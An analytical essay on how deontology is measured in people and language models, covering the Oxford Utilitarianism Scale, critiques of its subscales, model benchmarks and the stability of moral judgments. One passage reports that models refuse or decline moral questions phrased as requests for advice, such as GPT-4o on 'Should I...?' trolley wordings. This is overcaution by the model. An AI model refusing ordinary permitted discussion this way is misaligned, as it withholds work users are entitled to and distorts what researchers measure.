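Kahane and colleagues designed their scale to measure both willingness to harm people for the greater good and equal concern for strangers, which might mean giving away much of one's income. Dilemmas about such harm don't measure this concern. The researchers collected more than 200 items from earlier research, but most were variants of the footbridge and switch cases, so they also drew on the philosophical literature. After removing duplicates and unclear items, they had 94. Eleven moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer and several opponents of consequentialism, rated how well each item would distinguish utilitarians from others. The researchers used their comments to produce a revised set of 77 items.

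Next, 960 online participants rated their agreement with the 77 items from 1 to 7. Kahane and colleagues ran ten rounds of exploratory factor analysis, dropping items that didn't load on any factor, and ended with 35 items in four factors. They discarded two factors and shortened the others to nine items in all, removing those that loaded weakly, overlapped or worsened the fit. In substance, the nine items are:

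| Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|
| One must sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save another person's life in an emergency | It is right to harm an innocent person as a necessary means to helping several others |
| People should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure | A short period of political oppression should be used if nothing else will secure people's overall happiness |
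| People should care equally about everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them | It is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb from killing hundreds |
| Failing to help someone is just as wrong as harming them | Innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall |
| It is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if donating it would help others a great deal | |

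The *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* scoring sheet alternates items on impartial beneficence with items on instrumental harm, and each subscale has its own mean. A two-factor model fitted well (CFI 0.967), and again in a new sample of 282 people (0.975). The subscales correlated at only 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in the second, so a person's view of torturing someone to stop a bomb barely predicts whether they think we must donate a kidney. People with more empathic concern scored higher on beneficence (0.33) and slightly lower on acceptance of harm (−0.16).

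The two factors that Kahane and colleagues discarded may matter more for deontology than the two they kept. One contained items such as "Some moral rules should never be broken, no matter how good the consequences", and the other was about lying and promises. Adding the first to the model lowered the CFI to 0.913. Kahane and colleagues also argued that many non-utilitarians reject absolute rules and few people think lying is never permissible, so neither factor would distinguish utilitarians from non-utilitarians. These are good reasons to leave the items out of a utilitarianism scale, but they were the most direct statements of deontology in the pool.

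The results for religious people suggest that this makes a difference. More religious people tended to reject traditional moral rules less, as measured by six of the discarded items (correlation of −0.48), but religiosity was almost unrelated to accepting instrumental harm (−0.06). If believing in unbreakable rules and refusing to harm innocent people were the same attitude, the two correlations should be similar. One of the six items concerns sexual morality, which could account for some of the gap.

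For one analysis, Kahane and colleagues labelled people "deontologists" if they scored below the midpoint on both subscales, as 118 of the 282 did. They warned readers not to treat this as a firm category, and said they did not design the scale to tell non-utilitarian views apart. Someone who would neither torture a stranger nor give up a kidney may have deontological principles, or may just be squeamish and rather selfish.

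### How philosophers scored

A group of 81 people working in moral philosophy, just over half of them graduate students, also completed the scale. The 11 act utilitarians, who judge each act by its results, scored far above the 18 non-Kantian deontologists on both subscales, with a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations on instrumental harm. Total scores correlated at 0.76 with the philosophers' ratings of how utilitarian they were, from 1 to 10. But before rating themselves, they read that a follower of Ross should give a low rating and an absolutist Kantian the lowest, so the question assumed that these views fall on a single line.

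Among these philosophers, the two subscales correlated at 0.75. Kahane and colleagues suggest that studying philosophy may teach people to connect the two ideas, or that people who already connect them are drawn to the subject. Recruitment may also have raised the correlation, because invitations went both to groups that lean towards utilitarianism, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and to groups that lean against it, such as the Anscombe Bioethics Centre. Mixing opposing camps tends to strengthen the correlation between any two opinions on which they differ.

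### Why both results can hold

Factor analysis can find only the dimensions on which a test's items differ. A test of 12 addition problems would probably yield one factor, and adding vocabulary questions might yield a second, but neither result would be wrong. Laakasuo and Sundvall's dilemmas all concern harming someone for a greater good, and they form a single factor. The instrumental harm subscale covers the same subject and also forms a single factor. Kahane and colleagues found a second factor because they added items in which nobody has to harm anyone.

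Neither study establishes that deontology is the opposite of utilitarianism. The first shows that people who accept one sacrifice tend to accept others, and the second shows that this tendency has little to do with generosity to strangers. People who accept sacrifices may not even be more willing to break other moral rules. In earlier research that Kahane and colleagues cite, they were no more willing than others to approve of lying for the greater good.

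### Can a Kantian endorse impartial beneficence?

In *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, Mihailov (2021) argues that the beneficence subscale doesn't distinguish utilitarians from Kantians. Kant thought that moral duties apply to all rational beings and that everyone has a duty to help people in need. He also praised the "friend of human beings", who takes an active interest in the welfare of the whole human race. Such a person would score high on beneficence and low on instrumental harm.

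According to Mihailov, the subscale also leaves out the distinctive feature of utilitarian beneficence, the demand to *maximise* welfare. People can believe that they must give generously to strangers without believing that they must always do the most good possible. Kahane and colleagues concede that the scale doesn't measure maximising directly. To do that, they say, a researcher would have to find out whether people would sacrifice 20 people to save 21, as well as one to save five.

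We can test Mihailov's argument on the item about caring equally for everyone. A Kantian can accept its first half, since every person's humanity counts as an end, but the second half, which forbids favouring those close to us, is harder to accept. Kant's duty to help seems loose enough to let a mother help her own child first. Mihailov replies that a theory built on a single principle, like Kant's, must set personal relationships aside, and that deontologists who defend favouritism usually start from intuitions about particular cases. His reply explains why some deontologists reject impartiality, but it doesn't show that Kant's principle forbids all favouritism.

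The item that equates failing to help with harming is clearer evidence against Mihailov's view, since Kantians, like most deontologists, distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Mihailov agrees that this item doesn't belong, and says it has nothing to do with impartiality and artificially lowers Kantians' scores. But it is the item most likely to separate Kantians from utilitarians, so removing it would make his complaint about the rest of the subscale even more justified. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* in effect removed it by giving its models only the first six items on the scoring sheet.

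Even with the item included, a Kantian could score high. If she gave 7 to the three items about self-sacrifice, 4 to the item about caring equally and 1 to the item about failing to help, her average would be 5.2, well above the average of 3.65 among the 282 ordinary respondents.

The philosophers' scores seem to contradict this, because the self-described Kantians scored lowest. Mihailov answers that many of the participants worked in applied ethics, where caricatures of Kant are common, and that answering the harm items alongside the others may have biased non-utilitarians against the whole scale. Neither explanation has supporting evidence yet. A simpler reply is that only four of the 22 deontologists called themselves Kantians, too few to show what Kantians in general think. Mihailov proposes asking experts on Kant how easily one could justify each beneficence item in Kantian terms, without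 showing them the harm items or adding up their ratings.

### The Greatest Good Benchmark

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Oxford scale for language models. The original instructions explain only the answers 1, 4 and 7, and models are sensitive to which answers a prompt lists and in what order. Marraffini and colleagues therefore wrote six versions of the instructions, each listing all seven answers, and averaged the results. Two versions use only words and four use numbers, some with the order or the meaning of the numbers reversed. A model that always chose 7 would strongly agree in two of the numbered versions and strongly disagree in the other two, so its average across those four would be a neutral 4.

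Marraffini and colleagues tested 15 models from seven companies, most released in 2023 or 2024. Each model answered every version of every item ten times, for a total of 540 answers per model. Each time, it copied out the statement and reasoned about it before answering. The researchers discarded five of the 30 subscale averages because the answers varied too much, though they chose the cutoff by eye.

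To check that the results did not depend on the nine original statements, the researchers had GPT-4 write 110 more in the same style. Three experts in utilitarianism reviewed them, and 90 remained after corrections. Nine models answered the new statements, and no average changed by more than 0.8 points. This gives some reassurance about the wording, but GPT-4 based the new statements on the old ones, so they probably have the same gaps. No people answered the new statements, and neither did GPT-4, Claude or Gemini.

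The table gives results on the original nine items for six of the models.

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. The claim about harm holds for nearly all of them. Of the 11 models with usable harm scores, ten scored below the human average, nine of them significantly. The claim about beneficence fits the smaller models better, since GPT-4 scored about the same as ordinary people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored lower.

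Marraffini and colleagues compared the models with the philosophers that Kahane and colleagues had surveyed, found no school that matched, and called the models' pattern an "artificial morality". But that pattern combines high beneficence with low acceptance of harm, which is what Mihailov expects of a Kantian, and the Kantians in the comparison were the same four people. Under the labels that Kahane and colleagues used for ordinary people, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus would be "deontologists" because they scored below 4 on both subscales. Gemma would not, although on Mihailov's view it looks the most Kantian of the four.

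### Why the profile does not identify a deontologist

On the harm subscale, deontologists can be identified only by their disagreement with statements in favour of torture, oppression and the killing of innocents. A model could disagree with these because its developers trained it to avoid endorsing violence. Keshmirian and colleagues expected such safety training to make models especially sensitive to direct, active harm. Agreement with the beneficence items is just as easy to explain without Kantian ethics, since they sound kind and a model can't make the sacrifices they describe, such as giving up a leg or a kidney.

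Refusals may also distort a model's score. When a model declined to answer, for example by replying that a language model can't make moral judgments, Marraffini and colleagues coded the answer as 0. They do not explain whether they included these zeros in the averages. If they did, a model that answered 3 four times and refused once would average 2.4 instead of 3, and the refusal would look like stronger opposition to harm.

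There is direct evidence that a model's caution can be mistaken for deontology. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers to trolley problems than o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. He found that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers in the switch case because the phrase "Should I...?" sounded like a request for advice and triggered safety refusals. With other wordings, such as "Is it morally permissible...?", all four models tended to give the utilitarian answer.

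This counts against reading GPT-4o's original answers as a deontological commitment, but it doesn't show that the models are utilitarians. Many deontologists also think that turning the trolley is permissible, and something can be permissible without being what one should do. The footbridge case is more informative because deontologists typically forbid pushing the man. The reasoning models still tended to give more utilitarian answers than the others in that case, but they often refused to answer or gave a non-utilitarian answer.

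### Evidence that would separate the readings

A better test would use cases in which a deontologist, a respondent who dislikes harm and an evasive respondent would behave differently.

| Case | Deontologist | Averse to harm | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly breaking a promise to a dead friend in order to give more to charity | Objects | Has little objection | Gives no clear answer |
| Telling someone a painful truth after promising to be honest | Tells the truth | Holds back | Gives no clear answer |
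| Killing one person as a means, compared with causing the same death as a side effect | Objects more to killing as a means | Objects equally to both | Gives no clear answer to either |
| "Should I do this?" compared with "Should Adam do this?" | Gives the same verdict | Gives the same verdict | Answers the second more readily |

The promise to the dead friend is probably the most useful case, because breaking it hurts nobody and does some good. Not every deontologist would object to breaking it, since a follower of Ross might think the charity's work important enough to outweigh the promise. Varying the size of the donation would help, because a Rossian should object to breaking the promise for a small gain but not for a large one, while someone who cares only about harm should not object in either case.

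Researchers could also learn more from existing data by reporting items separately. The harm subscale includes items on torturing someone for information, which uses the victim as a means, and on collateral damage, which may be only a foreseen side effect. A supporter of double effect could reject the first and accept the second, but a subscale average hides the difference. Researchers should report the number of refusals for each item and leave refusals out of the averages.

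Finding that a model's answers came from safety training would not settle whether it reasons deontologically, because people also learn their principles from others. Giving the model the same cases before and after that training would be more useful. If it became stricter only about violence, aversion to harm would explain the change. If it also became stricter about telling harmless lies and breaking promises to the dead, which the training had not covered, that would be better evidence of something like deontology.

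## Can a few items represent many kinds of deontology?

Even if researchers could separate deontologists from people who simply dislike harm, they would still have to decide which kinds of deontology to measure. Kant, Ross and Scanlon disagree about what makes an act wrong, and a short questionnaire can cover only a few of their ideas.

Friedland, Emich and Cole (2020), in *Uncovering the moral heuristics of altruism*, had room for four. Their 12-item questionnaire also covers utilitarianism, virtue theory and egoism, and they gave it to 1,015 Americans in a study of why people make sacrifices for others. The deontology items say, in substance, that:

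- the respondent tries to keep every moral rule;
- the respondent tries to be logical in thought and action, whatever the circumstances;
- meaning well matters more than achieving a good result;
- nobody should have to suffer so that other people can gain.

Friedland and colleagues wanted the items to capture a sense of duty, a commitment to logic, a rejection of consequentialism and an aversion to exploiting people.

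The item on moral rules comes closest to Kant's absolutism, but it describes what someone tries to do rather than a principle. Ross could agree with it, because on his view someone who breaks a promise to save a life has done what morality requires. Even an act utilitarian could agree, if their only moral rule is to do the most good.

The item on logic comes from Kant's formula of universal law, according to which some policies defeat themselves when everyone adopts them. Friedland and colleagues contrast this with utilitarianism, which they think rests on emotion, and one of their utilitarian items ranks feeling good above acting logically. Few utilitarians would accept that description, and Bentham wanted people to calculate the consequences of their actions. People can also try to act logically while doing wrong, for example when planning a burglary.

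Preferring good intentions to good results fits Kant's view that a shopkeeper's fair prices have no moral worth if he charges them only because they are good for business. It fits rights-based deontology less well, because on that view a bystander who turns the trolley away from five workers may act permissibly even if he does so out of hatred for the one worker it will kill.

The item on suffering resembles Kant's formula of humanity, but the formula allows people to bear burdens for others, and his duty to help sometimes requires them to. A supporter of the doctrine of double effect can also accept suffering that is only a side effect. An egoist unwilling to give up anything for others might agree with the item more readily than Kant would.

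The answers did not produce a deontology factor. Among 315 students, the items on rules and logic grouped with two virtue-theory items, which say that acting ethically is fulfilling and makes one a better person. The item on intentions grouped with the items on promoting the most happiness for the most people and on feeling good. The item on suffering paired with "Too much of anything is bad", but people who agreed with one tended to reject the other. The same grouping fitted the answers of 317 online workers well and those of 383 people on charity walks somewhat less well.

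Friedland and colleagues conclude that ordinary people see deontology and virtue as intertwined. They may be right, but the four items in the combined factor also describe the conscientious person many respondents would like to be. Their explanation for the pair about suffering and excess is less convincing. They call it "self-abnegation", a felt obligation towards suffering and self-denial, but someone can reject the claim that no one should ever have to suffer for others just because she thinks people should pay taxes. The pair's alpha also fell from 0.73 among the students to 0.32 among the walkers.

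### What the published items leave out

Other scales have different gaps. For each form of deontology, the table below lists the closest items and what they fail to cover. It draws on 32 items: Robinson's five deontological items, the four above, the fourteen acts that Piazza and Landy asked about, and the nine items of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

| Form of deontology | Closest items | What is missing |
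|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibitions | Some rules should never be broken (Robinson) | Very little |
| Kant's formula of universal law | None | Any mention of what would happen if everyone acted the same way |
| Kant's formula of humanity | Some aspects of humanity are sacred (Robinson) | Whether the person affected could agree |
| Ross's duty of fidelity | Lying, breaking promises (Piazza and Landy) | A way to say that only a weightier duty justifies the act |
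| Ross's duties of gratitude and reparation | None | Both duties |
| Rights over one's body and property | Killing, torture, stealing (Piazza and Landy) | Consent |
| Doing harm is worse than allowing it | Failing to help is as wrong as harming (Oxford, if the person disagrees) | Cases that compare the two |
| Intending harm is worse than foreseeing it | Harm as a means, and collateral damage (Oxford, if the answers differ) | Cases with equal harm |
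| Special obligations | People should not favour those close to them (Oxford, if the person disagrees) | Whether favouring them is a duty or merely allowed |
| Scanlon's contractualism | None | Principles that nobody could reasonably reject |
| Threshold deontology | Torture to stop a bomb from killing hundreds (Oxford, if the person agrees) | A way to tell the person from a utilitarian |

The items cover absolutism well, but none covers universal law, gratitude, reparation or contractualism. Respondents can express several other forms only by disagreeing with a statement that Kahane and colleagues wrote to identify utilitarians. The items also cover little of Kant's ethics beyond his prohibitions. *MoReBench*, which tests models on Kant's and Scanlon's theories separately, describes Kantian duties to develop one's talents and to promote other people's happiness, but neither Robinson nor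 Friedland and colleagues wrote a deontology item about these duties.

Researchers also disagree about what deontology includes. Baugher and Weisbord's *Egoism, Justice, Rights, and Utilitarianism* combines justice and rights in one five-item scale of rule-based ethics. The Multidimensional Ethics Scale and an older questionnaire, the Managerial Value Profile, score justice and deontology separately. The same concern for justice would therefore count as deontology in one study and as an alternative to it in another.

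### How a total score can mislead

Adding more forms of deontology to a scale creates a new problem if researchers then add up the answers. Consider a scale with two "never" items and two items on which duties can be outweighed:

- Some rules should never be broken.
- It is never right to harm an innocent person.
- A promise matters in itself, though a more serious duty can outweigh it.
- We owe something to people who have helped us, though other duties may come first.

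An absolutist, a follower of Ross and a utilitarian might answer as follows, where 5 means complete agreement.

| Respondent | Two "never" items | Two "outweighed" items | Average | Average with the last two reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutist | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Follower of Ross | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Utilitarian | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The absolutist and the follower of Ross disagree about every item, but both average 3.5. This wouldn't matter for some purposes, because the score still separates them from the utilitarian. But 3.5 looks like a moderate score, and neither of them has moderate opinions. Someone who answered "agree" to every item would average 4 and appear more deontological than either.

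A researcher who equates deontology with absolutism might treat the "outweighed" items as expressing the opposite view and reverse-score them. The follower of Ross would then average 1.5 and look less deontological than the utilitarian.

### Why consistency can work against breadth

Standard methods of choosing items would probably remove this problem by dropping the items that identify one kind of deontologist. In a sample with equal numbers of these three kinds of respondent, the "never" items correlate at −0.28 with the "outweighed" items, and Cronbach's alpha for the whole scale is only 0.42. If the researcher drops the two "outweighed" items, alpha rises to 1, because each respondent gives the same answer to both "never" items. The shorter scale would appear much more reliable, but it would measure only absolutism.

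Covering a variety of duties conflicts with getting a high alpha even when all the items correlate positively. Alpha rises with the items' average correlation, so researchers can easily raise it by using near-duplicates. Four near-paraphrases of "It is wrong to break a promise" might correlate at 0.7, which gives an alpha of 0.90. Four items on promises, gratitude, rights and family obligations might correlate at only 0.3, which gives 0.63. Nine items correlating at 0.3 would still give only 0.79.

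Yet the four varied items could be the better measure of a general deontological tendency. Suppose this tendency accounts for 30 per cent of the variance of every item, and the paraphrases correlate more highly only because answers to them also depend on opinions about promises. If each item has a variance of 1 and the average correlation between items is r, the total of four items has a variance of 4 + 12r, and the general tendency contributes 4² × 0.3 = 4.8 to it. That is 4.8 out of 7.6, or 63 per cent, for the varied items, but only 4.8 out of 12.4, or 39 per cent, for the paraphrases, even though the paraphrases have the higher alpha.

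Real scales may show something similar. In the German study by Teichmann and colleagues, the EPQ-5's idealism items had a much higher alpha than Robinson's deontological items. But Teichmann and colleagues treat an average correlation between items of 0.2 to 0.4 as a sign that each item contributes information, and warn that a much higher average may mean the items are redundant. Robinson's items fall within that range, while the idealism items average 0.57, so by that standard the scale with the lower alpha has the better items.

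### A trait or an index?

How much this matters depends on how a deontology score relates to the answers behind it. Alpha and factor analysis assume *reflective* measurement, in which a trait causes the answers. Anxiety is a plausible example, since someone who becomes more anxious will tend to worry more and sleep worse. Answers about worry and sleep should correlate because they have a common cause, and a researcher who drops one item loses some precision but still measures anxiety.

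In *formative* measurement, the items together form an index. For example, researchers often calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation. These parts don't have to rise and fall together, since a lawyer who loses her job loses income but keeps her degree. A low alpha is therefore no objection to such an index, but omitting a part such as education would change what the index means.

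Friedland and colleagues chose their deontology items as one would for a formative index, writing one item for each of four components of deontology. They then tested the items as a reflective scale, regrouping them by their correlations, and this left two of the four components outside the combined deontology and virtue score. If those components are parts of deontology, weak correlations were a poor reason to move them.

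It isn't clear which approach suits deontology. People may have a general respect for duty that makes them care about promises, gratitude and rights, in which case a few well-chosen items could measure it. Or they may learn these duties separately, from their parents, their religion or their job. The low correlations in the German data are consistent with either a weak general trait or a collection of loosely related beliefs.

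Suppose a researcher builds an index that gives one point for each of Ross's seven duties that a person accepts. A utilitarian who accepts only the duty of beneficence would get the same score as someone whose only moral conviction is that we must not injure others. Leaving out beneficence would separate them, but followers of Ross would then lose a point for a duty they accept. The researcher would also have to decide whether gratitude should count as much as not injuring people, which can't be determined from correlations.

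### In defence of short scales

The best argument for a short scale is that deontologists share the belief that an act can be wrong even if it has the best results. Kant, Ross, Scanlon and threshold deontologists could all accept this, and an act utilitarian would have to reject it. A few items stating this belief could be enough for a researcher who only wants to separate deontologists from act utilitarians. But many existing items make stronger claims. For example, some people who hold this belief would reject "Some rules should never be broken."

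In practice, the scales seem to share only a modest core. Deontology, formalism and idealism were only moderately correlated in the German sample, so a researcher using a different scale would have identified rather different people as deontologists.

Friedland and colleagues also had a practical reason to keep their questionnaire short. People had to be able to complete it just before deciding whether to give something away, and the researchers worried that a long one would burden respondents and reduce their attention. They acknowledge that their questionnaire leaves many subtypes of each theory unmeasured. Omitting these subtypes is reasonable when deontology is one variable among many, but harder to justify when it is the subject of the study, since most adults can manage 30 short statements.

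A researcher may also care only about prediction. In *Ethical Orientation and Research Misconduct Among Business Researchers*, Fink, Gartner and colleagues (2022) asked 1,031 business scholars to imagine that a client who would fund their next project wanted some unwelcome results left out of a report. The scholars rated how likely they were to comply, then rated a few possible reasons for their choice. Those who gave more weight to deontological reasons said they were much less likely to comply (a correlation of −0.61), while those who gave more weight to consequentialist reasons were slightly more willing (0.19).

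The first of these correlations is large, but it isn't really a prediction, because the scholars rated statements such as "I chose this option because some behaviors are definitely right or wrong" after making their choice. Someone who has just refused to suppress results will naturally find that sentence a good explanation, whatever led to the refusal. The article's list of items also repeats the consequentialist items under the deontological heading, so readers can check the wording of only the one deontological item quoted in the text.

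A score that predicted conduct would be useful even if nobody knew what it measured, just as an insurer can use a driver's age without a theory of ageing. But Fink and colleagues also recommend that researchers develop an ethical orientation based on maxims instead of expected consequences. The score can support that advice only if it measures commitment to maxims and not, say, strictness or pride in one's integrity.

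### Subscales and profiles

The most direct remedy is to score each form of deontology separately. *Developing a Multidimensional Scale for Ethical Decision Making* presents one of the few questionnaires that attempt this, the Managerial Ethical Profile. Managers report how much various ethical considerations influence their decisions, and the scale gives eight scores, including one for act deontology and one for rule deontology. Act deontology usually means judging what duty requires in each situation, while rule deontology means following general rules. These two scores could distinguish a cautious case-by-case thinker from a strict rule-follower, but not Kant from Scanlon, or a defender of rights from someone who cares mainly about promises.

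More subscales require more items. If the items for each form of deontology correlate at 0.5, four are enough for an alpha of 0.80, so five forms need 20 items. If they correlate at only 0.3, each form needs about ten items, so five forms need about 50.

*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) takes a similar approach with four language models. It gives their responses separate scores for deliberation, based on Kantian practical reason; for consistency in applying values across contexts, based on universalizability; and for attention to other people as individuals with claims of their own, based on Scanlon's contractualism. These scores measure different qualities of reasoning, but they don't clearly distinguish between ethical theories. A utilitarian model could deliberate carefully and apply its principle consistently, and an egoist could at least be consistent.

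With several scores per person, researchers can compare profiles instead of totals. In the four-item example, the absolutist would score 5 for "never" and 2 for "outweighed", and the follower of Ross would score 2 and 5. *Creating Managerial Ethical Profiles* used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores, to derive five clusters from the eight subscales of the Managerial Ethical Profile. But the sample had only 82 people, and the study analysed academics and students separately from small business managers. Five clusters in each group would contain about eight people each on average, so a few different respondents could easily change the clusters. Reporting the separate scores keeps the useful information without this risk.

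### Forced choices

A forced choice between duties can show which one a person would put first, which subscales can't do because someone can strongly agree with all of them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models learn general values or superficial preferences, builds conflicts between six of Ross's duties (beneficence, fidelity, justice, not harming others, reparation and self-improvement) and leaves out gratitude. A researcher who used all 15 pairs of these duties in several settings could estimate a respondent's order of priority. Ross thought that a duty's weight depends on the situation, so the order might well change between settings, which would also be informative.

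A good forced choice also has to rule out easy compromises. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a way to check this. A language model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted dilemmas from four classical works and translated each into logical statements describing the situation and two duties. A program called Z3 then checked whether the agent could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

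This check is reliable only if the translation is accurate. Suppose a doctor has promised to keep a patient's illness secret but also has a duty to warn the patient's wife. If the model left out the option of persuading the patient to tell her himself, the program would wrongly report a true conflict. Kant would object to the check altogether, because he denied that genuine obligations can conflict.

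Choosing between duties doesn't reveal a theory either, because a Kantian and a contractualist may both put a promise before a favour. To separate them, a researcher could take a verdict that both accept, such as the one in Transplant, and ask respondents for the best reason for it. The options might be that the healthy man has not consented, that nobody could will all surgeons to act this way, or that the man could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Many people would find all three persuasive, so there should be an option to say so. Kosteletos and colleagues criticise an older questionnaire, the Survey of Ethical Theoretic Aptitudes, for forcing respondents to choose between answers that were not opposites.

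### Expert review and longer tests

Experts can find many of these gaps before anyone takes the test. Mihailov proposed that experts on Kant judge each item in the Oxford scale's impartial beneficence subscale, and his own reading of the items shows why this helps. He points out that only one of the five items concerns impartiality, while three concern self-sacrifice and one equates failing to help with harming.

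The same method would work for deontology. A Kantian, a follower of Ross, a rights theorist, a contractualist and a utilitarian could each say whether their theory requires, permits or rules out agreement with an item. Items that all four deontologists must accept and the utilitarian must reject would measure the shared core. Items on which the deontologists differ would belong in subscales. This would cost little compared with recruiting a thousand respondents, and the reviewers would have flagged the item about acting logically at once.

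Items need testing on ordinary people even after experts have reviewed them. A Kantian might well have approved the item about good intentions, but respondents grouped it with promoting happiness. Friedland and colleagues suggest that people took it as praise for trying to do good. Asking a few respondents to explain their answers would have helped catch this.

Long tests are easier to give to language models than to people, because models don't get tired or bored. A researcher can give a model 300 items, each in a new conversation, for little more than the cost of computing the answers. Human volunteers could still provide a comparison if each answered a random 30 of the items. But a longer test doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of deontology. The 90 extra statements that GPT-4 helped to produce for the Greatest Good Benchmark imitated the original nine, and 300 variations on "Some rules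 should never be broken" wouldn't measure views about gratitude.

Researchers also cannot rely on models to bring up the missing theories. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked which ethical framework GPT-5 and two other models used at each step of their reasoning. In 621 cases with a stable framework, no model relied on contractarianism alone. The models could use only contractarianism when told to, though they had more trouble keeping it separate from other frameworks than they did with deontology. A test that recorded only the frameworks the models used without being told to would have missed this ability, so each form of deontology needs its own items.

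## Are the answers stable in people and in models?

Even a test that covers every form of deontology is of little use if the answers change whenever a researcher asks again. Some changes are harmless, as when a person thinks about a dilemma overnight and reaches a better answer, or a developer retrains a model to change what it says. But the answers of both people and models often change when nothing relevant has changed, which makes the measurements less reliable.

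### How steady people are

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). In each dilemma, one person would die so that five others could live. People answered on a scale from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 for "neither". The table shows three of the dilemmas and the average for all six. "Switched sides" means that a person's answer moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

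| Dilemma | Correlation | Changed their rating | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Average of six | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

A correlation alone can mislead. Transplant had the fewest changes of any dilemma but a below-average correlation. If nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, as seems likely, a few large changes are enough to lower the correlation, and those who switched sides on Transplant moved by 4.6 points on average.

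If a researcher classified people as deontologists or utilitarians by a single dilemma, about one in seven would get a different label a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider this error rate unacceptable, and some studies have relied on a single dilemma. Longer tests are more stable because the changes are scattered, so much of the error cancels out in an average. Nearly half of the participants never switched sides, and only about 5 per cent did so on three or more dilemmas. This helps explain why the CNI model's measure of sensitivity to norms, which draws on many dilemmas, was more stable over a month than single answers were over a week.

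An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues (2017) also found a correlation of 0.66, over at least eight days, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat their own result as a replication. But Helzer and colleagues correlated people's average answers across five yes-or-no dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged six correlations, one for each dilemma. Averages should be steadier than single answers, so the matching numbers don't show that people were equally consistent in the two studies.

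Better reasons don't seem to explain most of the changes. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, the odds of switching sides on a dilemma were about five times as high for those who had already switched on it. Someone who had found a better answer should have kept it. Only 16 per cent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and those among them who did switch sides accounted for about 19 per cent of the switches. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but these results suggest that most of the changes were noise or the effect of passing circumstances.

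People's answers to general moral statements don't seem to be more stable than their answers to dilemmas. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared dilemmas with items from two moral questionnaires and found them similarly stable. Published retest correlations for the harm items of one of these, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, range from 0.51 to 0.71.

People's answers also depend on how researchers present the cases. *Moral preference reversals* reports experiments, with 719 participants in total, in which people judged two acts, killing a person directly to save many and killing a person indirectly to save a few. People who saw the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but those who saw them side by side rated the indirect killing as worse, perhaps because the numbers were then easier to compare. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing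 effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing on the same people and concluded that the results count against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Training in philosophy may not make people's answers much more stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared philosophers, other academics and non-academics, testing whether the order of two scenarios affects how people judge them and then which general principles they accept. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite this work as evidence that irrelevant influences affect philosophers too.

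### Repeatable answers can still be unreliable

A researcher can test a model's stability by repeating the same prompt, rewording it, rearranging or relabelling the options, translating it, or asking again after the model is updated. A model can pass one of these checks and fail the others. Repeating the prompt is the easiest check to pass, because at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

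Suppose a model has a 52 per cent chance of answering "yes" to one wording of a question and a 48 per cent chance with another wording that means the same. At temperature 1, the two wordings give almost the same score. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so the first wording scores 100 per cent "yes" and the second scores 0. These scores are repeatable, but they are determined by a trivial difference in wording.

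Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on this and similar choices in *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values. They cite a warning that lowering the temperature may just move the variation from repeated answers into differences between questions, or introduce bias. Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical text. In one test, 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions, because the computation varied with how the server grouped requests. After engineers removed that source of variation, all 1,000 completions were the same.

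Asking a model the same question many times at a higher temperature shows the distribution of its answers, but only for one wording. In an analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from one repeat to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. This coefficient estimates how well scores would hold up under other test conditions. Testing new wordings or a different order of options is usually a better use of the same budget.

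Repeats can also make a study look more precise than it is. If answers to the same item correlate at ρ and each item gets n answers, the design effect is

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. For example, if ten items have 100 answers each and ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 99 = 90.1, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

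### Option labels and order

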